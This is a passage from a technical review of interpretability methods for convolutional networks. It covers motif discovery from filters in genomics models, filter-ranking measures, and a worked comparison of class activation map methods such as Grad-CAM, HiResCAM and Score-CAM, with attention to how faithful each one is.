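The table also shows that a database match is weak evidence. Without pooling, 24% of filters matched a known motif, but only about 1% matched one that was in the data. The number of filters that match a motif is also a poor guide to its importance. Koo and Eddy's motifs were all about equally common, yet some matched more filters than others, probably because they were easier to find from random starting weights. The twelve CTCF filters in *Basset* therefore don't prove that CTCF matters most.

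On real DNA, where the true motifs are less certain, 2% of filters matched a relevant motif without pooling, and 75% did with a pooling size of 25. As the filters became clearer, predictions became slightly worse, with the area under the precision-recall curve falling from 0.626 to 0.580. Increasing the number of filters from 30 to 120 reversed this drop.

Other designs encourage filters to learn whole motifs. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) replaced the first layer's ReLU with an exponential function. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) describes a training penalty on pairs of filters that respond to the same stretch of DNA. This discourages two filters from learning the same motif, but they can still each learn half of a long one.

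### What the strongest patches leave out

Selecting only patches above a cutoff can itself produce a pattern. *QTFPred* (2025), which introduces a network with simulated quantum circuits as filters, controls for this by comparing motifs from trained filters with motifs from filters whose weights are still random. For the transcription factor JUND, the average information content was 5.68 for the trained filters' motifs and 3.58 for the random filters' motifs. Training clearly made a difference, but the random filters' motifs still had substantial information content because patches that all strongly activate the same filter must resemble each other to some extent.

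The background frequency of each pattern matters too. *DNABERT2-CAMP* (2025) lists the sequences that produced the top 10% of activations in 8,720 promoters from the bacterium *E. coli*. Promoters are the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts. The most frequent sequences included AAAAAA and TAAAAA, but the list didn't reproduce the standard promoter motif, TATAAT. The paper interprets these sequences as flexible variants of that motif. But these promoters contain a lot of A and T anyway, so the filters might just be detecting this A and T content. Comparing how often the sequences occur in the selected patches and in all patches would help to separate the two explanations.

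In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a filter's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They switched off each filter of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 validation images. The 100 images with the highest average activation (0.2% of the total) accounted for 1.5% of a filter's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Most of the effect therefore came from images that activated the filter less strongly. Some filters also detect different things at different activation strengths. For example, one responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

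Retraining the network is another way to check a motif, because a pattern that appears in only one training run may be an accident of the starting weights. *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets* (2020) describes 1,000 trained networks and keeps only the known motifs that filters matched in at least 50 of them. This removes many chance patterns, but the networks could still share a mistake from the training data.

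Database searches remain common. In *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings for improving genome-wide transcription factor binding site* (2026), 160 of 320 first-layer filters matched a known motif at P < 0.05, including 36 that matched CTCF. Unless those P-values are corrected for the hundreds of motifs in the database, many matches could be due to chance. The 27 matches with P below one in a million are much more convincing. Even so, Koo and Eddy's results imply that a filter's real resemblance to a known motif doesn't prove that the network relies on that motif.

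Many geneticists now extract motifs without interpreting individual filters. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) argues that networks spread patterns over many filters, so a single filter may reveal little. Its method starts from an importance score for each letter of the input and groups similar high-scoring stretches into motifs. The resulting motifs depend on the accuracy of these scores rather than on how the network distributes patterns across filters. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) applies this approach to 945 networks covering 189 human cell types.

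### Ranking the filters

A filter can detect a pattern that the rest of the network doesn't use, so finding the pattern doesn't show that it affected the prediction. *DeepCpG* (2017), which describes a network for predicting chemical marks on DNA, therefore reports how often each of its 128 filter motifs occurs and the motif's estimated effect on the prediction.

Some methods rank filters using only their activations. *NetRNApan* (2025) scores a filter by taking its highest activation in each RNA sequence and comparing the averages for the two classes. By this measure, 135 of its 256 filters were informative. The score shows whether a filter distinguishes the classes, but later layers may not use that information.

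Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021), in *PCACE*, rank filters by how strongly their activations correlate with the class score. Their method treats each cell of a feature map as a variable, compresses these variables into fewer components, and then transforms the components and the class score to maximize their correlation. The resulting correlation is between 0 and 1 and can be high even if the original relationship is nonlinear.

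Other rankings use ablation, switching filters off one at a time. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measures both the fall in overall accuracy and the largest fall for any single class. The second measure is necessary because a large fall for one class may barely change overall accuracy. If removing a filter cuts accuracy on only one of 1,000 equally common classes, from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by just 0.05 percentage points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units in a small fully connected network mattered only for a specific class.

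Turning a filter off can mean setting its output to zero or to its average. Kelley and colleagues used the average, then summed the squared changes in predicted accessibility across cell types.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a network has three filters, A, B and C, and its score for "cat" is 2 × B + C. It labels an image a cat if the score is above 4.5. Three images of cats score 7, 9 and 11.

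| Filter | Activations on the three images | Correlation with the score | Accuracy with the filter set to 0 | Sum of squared score changes with the filter set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 100% | 8 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | None | 33% | 0 |

Filter A has no effect on the score, but correlates perfectly with it because A rises and falls with B. Filter B causes all the variation in the score, but the network still recognises every cat without it. The network needs filter C to recognise the cats, but C has no correlation with the score because its activation is the same in all these images. If the set also included images of other animals, on which C was inactive, the other two measures would show C's importance too.

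This may help to explain a surprising result in *PCACE*, which ranked the first-layer filters of an image classifier using 300 images of Egyptian cats. A filter that consistently highlighted the cat came last, while one that highlighted whatever was next to the cat came second. Casacuberta and colleagues conclude that networks encode much more than the main object. But all the images contained a cat, so a filter that responded similarly to every cat would have had a low correlation even if the network relied heavily on it. *PCACE* leaves removing the top filters to future work, so the ranking doesn't establish which filters the network relied on.

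Ablating filters one at a time, like removing input features one at a time, can miss those that matter only as a group. *Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019) addresses this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A filter's Shapley value is the improvement in accuracy from adding it to the network, averaged over every possible order of adding the filters. For example, suppose accuracy is 50% without two duplicate filters and 90% with either or both. Whichever filter comes first adds 40 points and the other adds none, so each has a Shapley value of 20 points.

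Ten filters can be added in over 3.6 million orders, so for larger layers Adamczewski and Park use a random sample of orders or consider only small groups of filters. They also tried a faster method that multiplies each filter's output by an adjustable number, a "switch", and trains the switches while the network's weights stay fixed. The switches in a layer must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The two methods produced similar rankings, which is reassuring, though some agreement was likely because both rank filters higher if they help the network predict the correct labels.

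## Class activation maps and how they weight feature maps

A class activation map shows which parts of an input counted towards one class. It is a heatmap built by adding up the feature maps of one layer, each multiplied by a weight for its importance to that class. Dozens of methods work this way and differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

### The original method

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. It works on networks in which global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and a single linear layer then computes the class scores. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages:

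score = w₁ × mean(A₁) + … + wₙ × mean(Aₙ)

Here Aₖ is feature map k and wₖ is the weight that connects it to the class. The formula has no bias because Zhou and colleagues set it to zero. A mean is the sum over a map's cells divided by the number of cells, Z. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the same score is also:

score = (1/Z) × sum over cells p of [w₁A₁(p) + … + wₙAₙ(p)]

The part in square brackets is CAM's value at cell p. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per cell.

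For example, the feature maps [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 2], [0, 2]] both have an average of 1. A class with weights 3 and −1 therefore has a score of 2. Its class activation map is [[12, −2], [0, −2]], which sums to 8, or 2 after division by the four cells. A class with weights 0 and 2 has the same score, but its map is [[0, 4], [0, 4]]. The evidence for the first class is at the top left, while the evidence for the second is on the right. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar difference in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

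The final step enlarges the class activation map to the size of the image. The original map divides the class score exactly among its cells, but the enlarged map does not give exact contributions for individual pixels.

Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, with networks trained only on image labels. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's highest value and boxed the largest connected region. The best result was a top-5 error of 37.1%, meaning that in 37.1% of images none of five guesses had both the right label and an accurate enough box. AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%.

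This was impressive for 2015, but the gap was larger on a fairer comparison. The 37.1% came from GoogLeNet with a box-selection rule that Zhou and colleagues had tuned on validation images. Without that rule the error was 42.9%, compared with 26.7% for GoogLeNet trained with boxes.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced average pooling with max pooling, the top-5 localisation error on the validation images rose from 43.0% to 45.3%. They argue that a high average requires activity across the whole object, whereas one distinctive part is enough to produce a high maximum.

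CAM's main drawback is that many networks lack the structure it requires. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain the networks on 1.3 million images. Accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points, but AlexNet's top-1 error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%.

An accurate bounding box is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. Draelos and Carin point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) that a network might recognise trains by the tracks, in which case a faithful map would mark the tracks rather than the train.

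### The common formula

Later methods keep the weighted sum but usually apply a ReLU to it:

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + … + αₙAₙ)

Here αₖ is the weight on feature map k. The ReLU sets cells that count against the class to zero. In the example above, it turns [[12, −2], [0, −2]] into [[12, 0], [0, 0]], so the heatmap no longer sums to the score. Software then usually rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which removes any indication of how high the score was.

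### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the linear layer's weights with gradients, which exist for any differentiable network. The weight on a feature map is the average gradient of the class score over the map's cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over cells p of ∂score/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, with no retraining. It can also explain scores other than class scores, and Selvaraju and colleagues used it on networks that caption images or answer questions about them.

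"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" compared Grad-CAM on the standard VGG-16 network with CAM on a modified version. Grad-CAM had a slightly lower top-1 localisation error, 56.5% versus 57.2%. But this measure counts every mislabelled image as an error, and the modified network mislabelled 33.4% of images while the original mislabelled 30.4%. Among correctly labelled images, the predicted bounding box was correct about 64% of the time with CAM and 62% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's lower error therefore came from the original network's more accurate classification rather than from better maps.

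Averaging the gradients can hide differences within a feature map. Suppose a network has a single feature map and, instead of pooling it, gives each cell its own weight in the final layer:

- Feature map: [[4, 0], [0, 4]]
- Final weights: [[1, 0], [0, −0.5]]

The score is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 2. The top-left cell raised it by 4 and the bottom-right cell lowered it by 2. The gradient at each cell is that cell's weight, so Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get (1 + 0 + 0 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.125 for the whole map. Both active cells then get a heatmap value of 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, so they appear to be equally strong evidence for the class.

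Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) write in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that averaging the gradients assumes a feature map is equally relevant everywhere. They consider this defensible when the object fills the picture, but questionable for a small target such as a lesion in a medical scan, where averaging dilutes a strong local gradient.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

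heatmap(p) = ReLU(sum over maps k of ∂score/∂Aₖ(p) × Aₖ(p))

In the example, HiResCAM gives 4 and −2 before the ReLU. These are the true contributions, and they sum to the score of 2. The calculation is the same as gradient × value for input features, but applied to hidden-layer activations.

The contributions are exact when a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. The gradients then equal the final weights, so each product is one of the terms the network adds up to get the score. The contributions leave out only the bias, which doesn't belong to any cell.

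With more layers in between, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the score is ReLU(a − 3) and the activation a is 4. The gradient is 1, so HiResCAM gives the cell a contribution of 4, although the score is only 1. Draelos and Carin therefore recommend the method for networks that end in one linear layer.

The difference between the two methods matters in practice. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the bottom of its images. Of the eight methods they tested, only HiResCAM never highlighted that area.

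### When CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree

If a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, all three methods produce the same heatmap from the last convolutional layer. The proof has three steps:

1. **Gradients.** The score contains the term wₖ × mean(Aₖ), and each cell makes up 1/Z of the mean. The gradient at every cell of map k is therefore wₖ/Z.
2. **Grad-CAM.** The average of Z gradients that all equal wₖ/Z is wₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, the heatmap at cell p is the sum over maps of (wₖ/Z) × Aₖ(p).
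3. **HiResCAM.** Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (wₖ/Z) × Aₖ(p) as well, so the sum is the same.

CAM's value at cell p is the sum of wₖ × Aₖ(p), which is Z times as large as Grad-CAM's value before the ReLU. A positive constant doesn't change which cells are negative, so the ReLU sets the same cells to zero in both maps, and rescaling each heatmap to the range 0 to 1 removes the constant.

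If the network in the example had averaged its feature map [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and multiplied the result by 2, the score would be 4 and the gradient at every cell would be 0.5. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would both give 2 at each active cell, while CAM would give 8.

Many well-known networks have this structure, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. For these, choosing between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters only at earlier layers. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers at the end, so the two methods can produce different maps even at its last convolutional layer.

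### Other uses of the gradient

LayerCAM, published in 2021, also uses a separate gradient for each cell, but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

heatmap(p) = ReLU(sum over maps k of ReLU(∂score/∂Aₖ(p)) × Aₖ(p))

In the example, LayerCAM gives 4 and 0. It differs more from HiResCAM when several feature maps are active at the same cell. If one map contributes 4 there and another contributes −3, HiResCAM gives 1 and LayerCAM gives 4. LayerCAM can therefore exaggerate the evidence at cells where the maps' contributions have opposite signs.

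LayerCAM is useful because it works at different depths. Early layers have finer grids but detect simple patterns, while late layers have coarse grids but respond to whole objects. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) state in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that combining LayerCAM's heatmaps from several layers outlines objects better than using a single layer.

XGrad-CAM also uses one weight per map, but calculates it as an average of the cells' gradients, weighted by each cell's share of the map's total activation. In the example, each active cell has half the activation, so the weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Both cells get a heatmap value of 1. The heatmap now sums to the score of 2, as HiResCAM's does, but it still doesn't show that one cell raised the score and the other lowered it.

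### Score-CAM

A gradient describes only a small change to the activations, and it can be close to zero even when a feature map matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, avoid gradients by testing each feature map's region of the image directly:

1. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by the result, which darkens the areas where the feature map is weak.
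3. Run the network on the masked image and subtract the class score of a baseline image, usually a black one.
4. Convert the results for all the feature maps into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function.

As a motivating example, Wang and colleagues compared three feature maps from one image, with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight covered the animal's head, but keeping only that region raised the class score the least of the three.

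This shows that the two methods measure different things, not that Grad-CAM's weight was wrong. Grad-CAM estimates the effect of changing one feature map. Score-CAM measures how well the network recognises the class from one region, which depends on every filter that responds there. Score-CAM therefore gives the same weight to two filters that are active in the same places, even if one of them has no effect on the network's output. This makes its weights better suited to comparing regions than to ranking filters.

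The softmax in step 4 makes every weight positive, so Score-CAM can't subtract evidence against the class. It also magnifies differences between scores, so a map that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times the weight.

Score-CAM can produce a clear heatmap even for a class to which the network assigns a very low probability. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" 0.2%, but the "tiger cat" heatmap still marked the cat. Wang and colleagues present this as a strength, because the method can separate the two animals. It also means that a clear heatmap is not evidence that the network gave the class a high probability.

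In one test, Wang and colleagues hid the half of each image that the heatmap ranked lowest. The network's confidence fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM because the method chooses its weights in a similar way, by hiding parts of the image and reading the score.

Score-CAM is slow mainly because it runs one full forward pass per feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps, so each heatmap takes more than 500 passes. Computers can process many masked images in parallel, though, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM only about eight times slower than gradient-based methods on their system.

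### Ablation-CAM

Ablation-CAM applies the filter ablation described earlier to a single image. It switches off one feature map at a time and uses the fraction of the score that is lost as the weight:

αₖ = (score − score without map k) / score

The worked example has only one feature map, and removing it lowers the score from 2 to 0, so its weight is 1 and both active cells get 4. Like Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM runs the network once for each map, but each run takes less computation because it can start from the altered layer instead of the image.

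Ablation-CAM doesn't reduce to CAM in a network with average pooling and one linear layer. Removing map k from such a network lowers the score by wₖ × mean(Aₖ), so the map's ablation weight depends on its average activation as well as its final weight. Suppose two maps have final weights of 2 and averages of 1 and 3. The score is 8, and the ablation weights are 2/8 = 0.25 and 6/8 = 0.75. A cell with an activation of 4 then gets 1 in the first map and 3 in the second, although both cells contribute equally to the score.

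The replacement value matters too. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes replacing a map's values with either zero or their average. If the average is taken over the map's own cells, the replacement has no effect in a network with global average pooling, because pooling reduces the map to the same average. All the weights would then be zero.

### Eigen-CAM

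*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) builds its heatmap from activations, without gradients or class scores. It arranges the activations in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map, then finds the table's first principal component, which is the combination of maps that accounts for the most activity. The heatmap shows how strongly each cell matches that combination.

Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class in its calculation, so it produces the same heatmap of an image for every class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heatmap can't show which animal supported which label.

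Bany Muhammad and Yeasin consider this independence an advantage. They made tiny changes to images that caused VGG-16 to predict the wrong class, and the Eigen-CAM heatmaps stayed almost the same. This stability is useful for finding objects, but it is a serious weakness when explaining a prediction, because a heatmap that doesn't change when the prediction does can't explain the change.

The Eigen-CAM paper reports a localisation error of 47.7% with VGG-16, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Grad-CAM's counts mislabelled images as errors and Eigen-CAM's doesn't depend on labels. Eigen-CAM produced an accurate bounding box in about 52% of all images, while Grad-CAM did so in about 62% of the images that VGG-16 labelled correctly.

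### The methods compared

The table shows each method's result for the worked example before the final ReLU. The true contributions of the two active cells are 4 and −2. The table omits CAM because the example network has no pooling layer.

| Method | Weight on the feature map | Extra computation | Values at the two active cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | Partial backward pass | 0.5 and 0.5 |
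| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | Partial backward pass | 1 and 1 |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each cell | Partial backward pass | 4 and −2 |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at each cell | Partial backward pass | 4 and 0 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the masked image | Full forward pass per map | 4 and 4 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fraction of the score lost without the map | Partial forward pass per map | 4 and 4 |
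| Eigen-CAM | First principal component | Matrix decomposition | 4 and 4 |

Any method with a single weight per feature map must give these two cells equal values, because their activations are equal. More accurate weights can't fix this. The problem is less obvious in real layers, which have hundreds of feature maps, because other maps may have different activations at the two cells.

### Time series

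The same methods work on time series if the filters slide along time instead of across an image. Each feature map is then a row of activations, and CAM's value at time step t is:

heatmap(t) = w₁A₁(t) + … + wₙAₙ(t)

*Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller, 2025) uses gradient-based class activation maps to help find groups of similar signals within a class. Each heatmap has one value between 0 and 1 for each time step.

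For data from several sensors, a heatmap over time doesn't show which sensor mattered. The filters in the first layer usually cover all the sensors at once and add up their signals. Suppose a filter adds the readings of two sensors:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sensor B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature map | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With a final weight of 1, the heatmap is 0, 3, 3. Step 2 mattered because of sensor A and step 3 because of sensor B, but swapping the two sensors' readings would produce the same heatmap. The first layer loses the information about which sensor mattered, so no choice of weights on later feature maps can recover it.

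One solution is to keep the sensors separate in the input. Bohne and colleagues use a dataset of hand gestures that joins the recordings from an accelerometer's three axes end to end in a single series of 945 values. A position in the heatmap then identifies both the axis and the time. However, readings from the same moment are 315 positions apart, so filters in early layers can't compare the axes.

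In *dCAM*, Boniol and Meftah (2022) designed a convolutional network that can compare sensors, along with a class activation map that marks both the sensor and the time. Based on tests with synthetic and real datasets, they call this method the only viable solution for data with several sensors. That claim is too strong in general, since gradient × value also gives a number for every sensor at every time step, but the method does address a limitation of ordinary class activation maps.

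### Recent developments

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers, published from 2016 onward, that propose or analyse class activation mapping methods. They describe a shift from methods that explain one class score with one coarse layer to methods that compare classes, combine layers, or explain transformers and models that match images to text.

Much of the work on convolutional networks tries to reduce the computation that methods like Score-CAM need. Cluster-CAM groups similar feature maps so that it needs fewer passes, and ReciproCAM, which alters positions in the feature maps instead of masking the image, reportedly runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM. Other methods replace the plain gradient with Shapley values or gradients averaged along a path. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule yet combines guaranteed faithfulness, fine detail, low computation and use on any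 model. They also find that researchers test their methods so differently that many published results can't be compared.

#### Comparing a class with its nearest rival

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a class scored higher than a similar class, rather than why it scored highly. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM's heatmap for the grosbeak highlights the blue body, which also raises the grandala's score.

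Finer-CAM takes the gradient of the difference between the two scores. This is the same as subtracting the weights:

αₖ = αₖ(class) − γ × αₖ(rival)

The number γ sets the strength of the comparison. When γ is 0, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 and average the result over the three most similar classes.

Suppose one feature map detects blue bodies and another detects the grosbeak's wing pattern, and each has an activation of 3 where it is active. The grosbeak's weights are 2 for the body and 1 for the wings, and the grandala's are 2 and 0. For the grosbeak, Grad-CAM gives the body 2 × 3 = 6 and the wings 1 × 3 = 3. Finer-CAM's weights are 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.6 × 0 = 1, so the body gets 2.4 and the wings get 3.

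Subtracting two finished heatmaps doesn't give the same result as Finer-CAM, because each heatmap has already been through a ReLU. If a cell has a value of −1 for the class and −5 for the rival class, the ReLU turns both into 0 and the difference is 0. Finer-CAM calculates −1 − 0.6 × (−5) = 2 and highlights the cell, even though it is evidence against both classes, because it is stronger evidence against the rival. An area that Finer-CAM highlights therefore doesn't necessarily raise the score of the class.

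Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM by hiding the top 5% of pixels and measuring how much more the network's confidence fell for the correct class than for the most similar one. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The gain is modest, and the test measures what Finer-CAM is designed to find. The result also depends on the comparison class, since the difference was 0.198 when Finer-CAM used only the network's second guess but 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM, when it used only the fourth.

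Explaining a class's probability instead of its score also produces a comparison, sometimes unintentionally. When a softmax converts scores into probabilities, the gradient of the probability p of a class is:

gradient of p = p × (gradient of the class score − average gradient of all class scores, weighted by their probabilities)

Grad-CAM can weight feature maps using the gradient of either a class's score or its softmax probability, p, and the two can produce different heatmaps for the same image. The gradient of p is proportional to the difference between the gradient of the class's score and the probability-weighted average of the score gradients for all classes. If p is close to 1, that average is almost entirely the class's own gradient, so the difference is close to zero.

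#### Between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose SVD-Fusion CAM, which arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average, and HiResCAM uses the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, which it finds with a singular value decomposition. SVD-Fusion CAM takes about 3% longer to run than Grad-CAM.

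This choice of patterns provably reproduces the gradients at least as accurately as any other choice of the same number. However, HiResCAM reproduces them perfectly because it discards nothing. Keeping fewer patterns is therefore justified only if the discarded ones are mostly noise, which the proof doesn't establish.

The method also combines layers, which strongly affects its results. In a typical network with a final grid of 7×7 cells, a tumour covering 3% of a scan fills only one or two cells, so no weighting can show its shape. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that adding a finer layer is worthwhile when the target covers fewer than about four cells.

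On brain scans, the highest point of the heatmap fell on the tumour 71% more often than with HiResCAM. Combining layers improved this measure by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects tested and by 1 point for the largest. So for small targets, the choice of layers can matter at least as much as the weighting formula.

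## When class activation maps mark the wrong parts of the input

A class activation map can highlight a part of the input that had no effect on the class score. This often happens because Grad-CAM and many similar methods multiply a whole feature map by a single weight. If a filter's activations affect the score in one part of the image, its activations everywhere else are added to the map with the same weight.

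### One weight for the whole map

Suppose a network has one feature map, [[4, 0], [0, 4]], and its final layer gives the top two cells a weight of 1 and the bottom two a weight of 0. The score is 4, all from the top-left cell. The bottom-right cell could take any value without changing the score. But Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by it, so both active cells get a heatmap value of 2.

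Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that a similar error occurs in a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights on the lower half of the feature maps to zero, then drew the filters and the other weights at random. With more than 20 filters, every cell whose image patch isn't completely black has a Grad-CAM value above zero when averaged over the random draws, even in the lower half, which the network can't use.

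The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns an average over random networks. Before the final ReLU, a cell's value is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive but would still leave any given cell in the unused half blank in about half of these networks. Trained networks aren't random, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also ran an experiment.

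One experiment used a modified VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer produced maps of 14×14 cells. The next layer's weights on the bottom nine rows of cells were fixed at zero. The top five rows have large receptive fields, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, had no effect on the output. The trained network was still a realistic classifier, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the restriction.

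Each test image had one animal in the unused strip and another of the same class above it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made the 100 images in STACK-MIX by joining parts of two photographs, and the 100 in STACK-GEN with an image generator. They then calculated how much of each heatmap's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) came from the strip. A uniform heatmap would score about 49%, the square root of 0.24.

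The test also included Grad-CAM++, which uses higher-order derivatives to calculate its weights, and Opti-CAM, which searches for weights that keep the class score high when the heatmap masks the image.

| Method | Share in the unused strip, STACK-MIX (%) | Share in the unused strip, STACK-GEN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
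| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Most methods scored well below 49%, so their heatmaps favoured the part of the image that the network could use, but everything they highlighted in the strip was still wrong. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap. It uses only the activations of the chosen layer, so the zeroed weights in the next layer do not affect its heatmap.

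HiResCAM scores zero because it multiplies each activation by its gradient, and the gradients are zero in the bottom nine rows of cells, which have no connection to the class score. LayerCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test, would score zero for the same reason.

The test images probably make the problem look worse than it usually is, because the filters that respond to the upper animal also respond to the lower one. If the strip contained only grass, those filters would be less active there. The experiment shows that these methods can highlight unused areas, but not how often they do so on ordinary photographs. An earlier paper, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), uses a similar test with grids of four images, some of which have no connection to the class score.

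### How Grad-CAM differs from the true contributions

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They replaced the global average pooling in ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with an extra convolutional layer, because with pooling the two methods would have produced identical heatmaps. Both networks still ended in one linear layer, so each cell's exact contribution to the score was easy to calculate.

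On ResNet-34, Draelos and Carin found that the average distance between Grad-CAM's heatmaps and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but this was guaranteed because its formula gives the true contributions in any network that ends in one linear layer. The experiment therefore shows that Grad-CAM's heatmaps differ from the contributions, but it doesn't measure HiResCAM's accuracy on other networks.

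Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers the two methods' heatmaps side by side, without saying which was which. Five workers answered three questions about each of 250 pairs of heatmaps. They more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes. They also more often judged it to be smoother or rounder for all 20 classes and more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, 71% of answers said that Grad-CAM's area was bigger and 14% said that HiResCAM's was. Potted plants were an exception, as 22% of answers said that Grad-CAM's area was bigger and 68% said that HiResCAM's was.

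Grad-CAM's heatmaps also matched the outlines of the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's did. The match was measured by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover. Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1% on ResNet-34, and 29.4% and 28.9% on DenseNet-121. Since HiResCAM's heatmaps were exact for these networks, Grad-CAM's higher overlap can't mean that it was more faithful. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads the highlighting beyond the locations the network used, and that this often covers more of the object.

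They also interpret HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that the networks relied partly on the background and other objects. That is possible, but overlap would also be low if the networks used only part of each object, such as a dog's face. Coarse heatmap cells can also lower the overlap because they can't follow an object's outline closely.

The difference between the methods could matter more in medicine. In two examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might conclude that the network was using the wrong organ. But two examples are too few to tell how common this is.

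### Map cells are not pixels

Even when a method gives each cell the right value, the enlarged heatmap can put that value in the wrong place. In the experiment with the unused strip, HiResCAM's heatmaps were always blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image had no effect on the score:

| Pixel rows, from the top | Can affect the class score | HiResCAM heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1–88 | Yes | Can be highlighted |
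| 89–170 | Yes | Always blank |
| 171–224 | No | Always blank |

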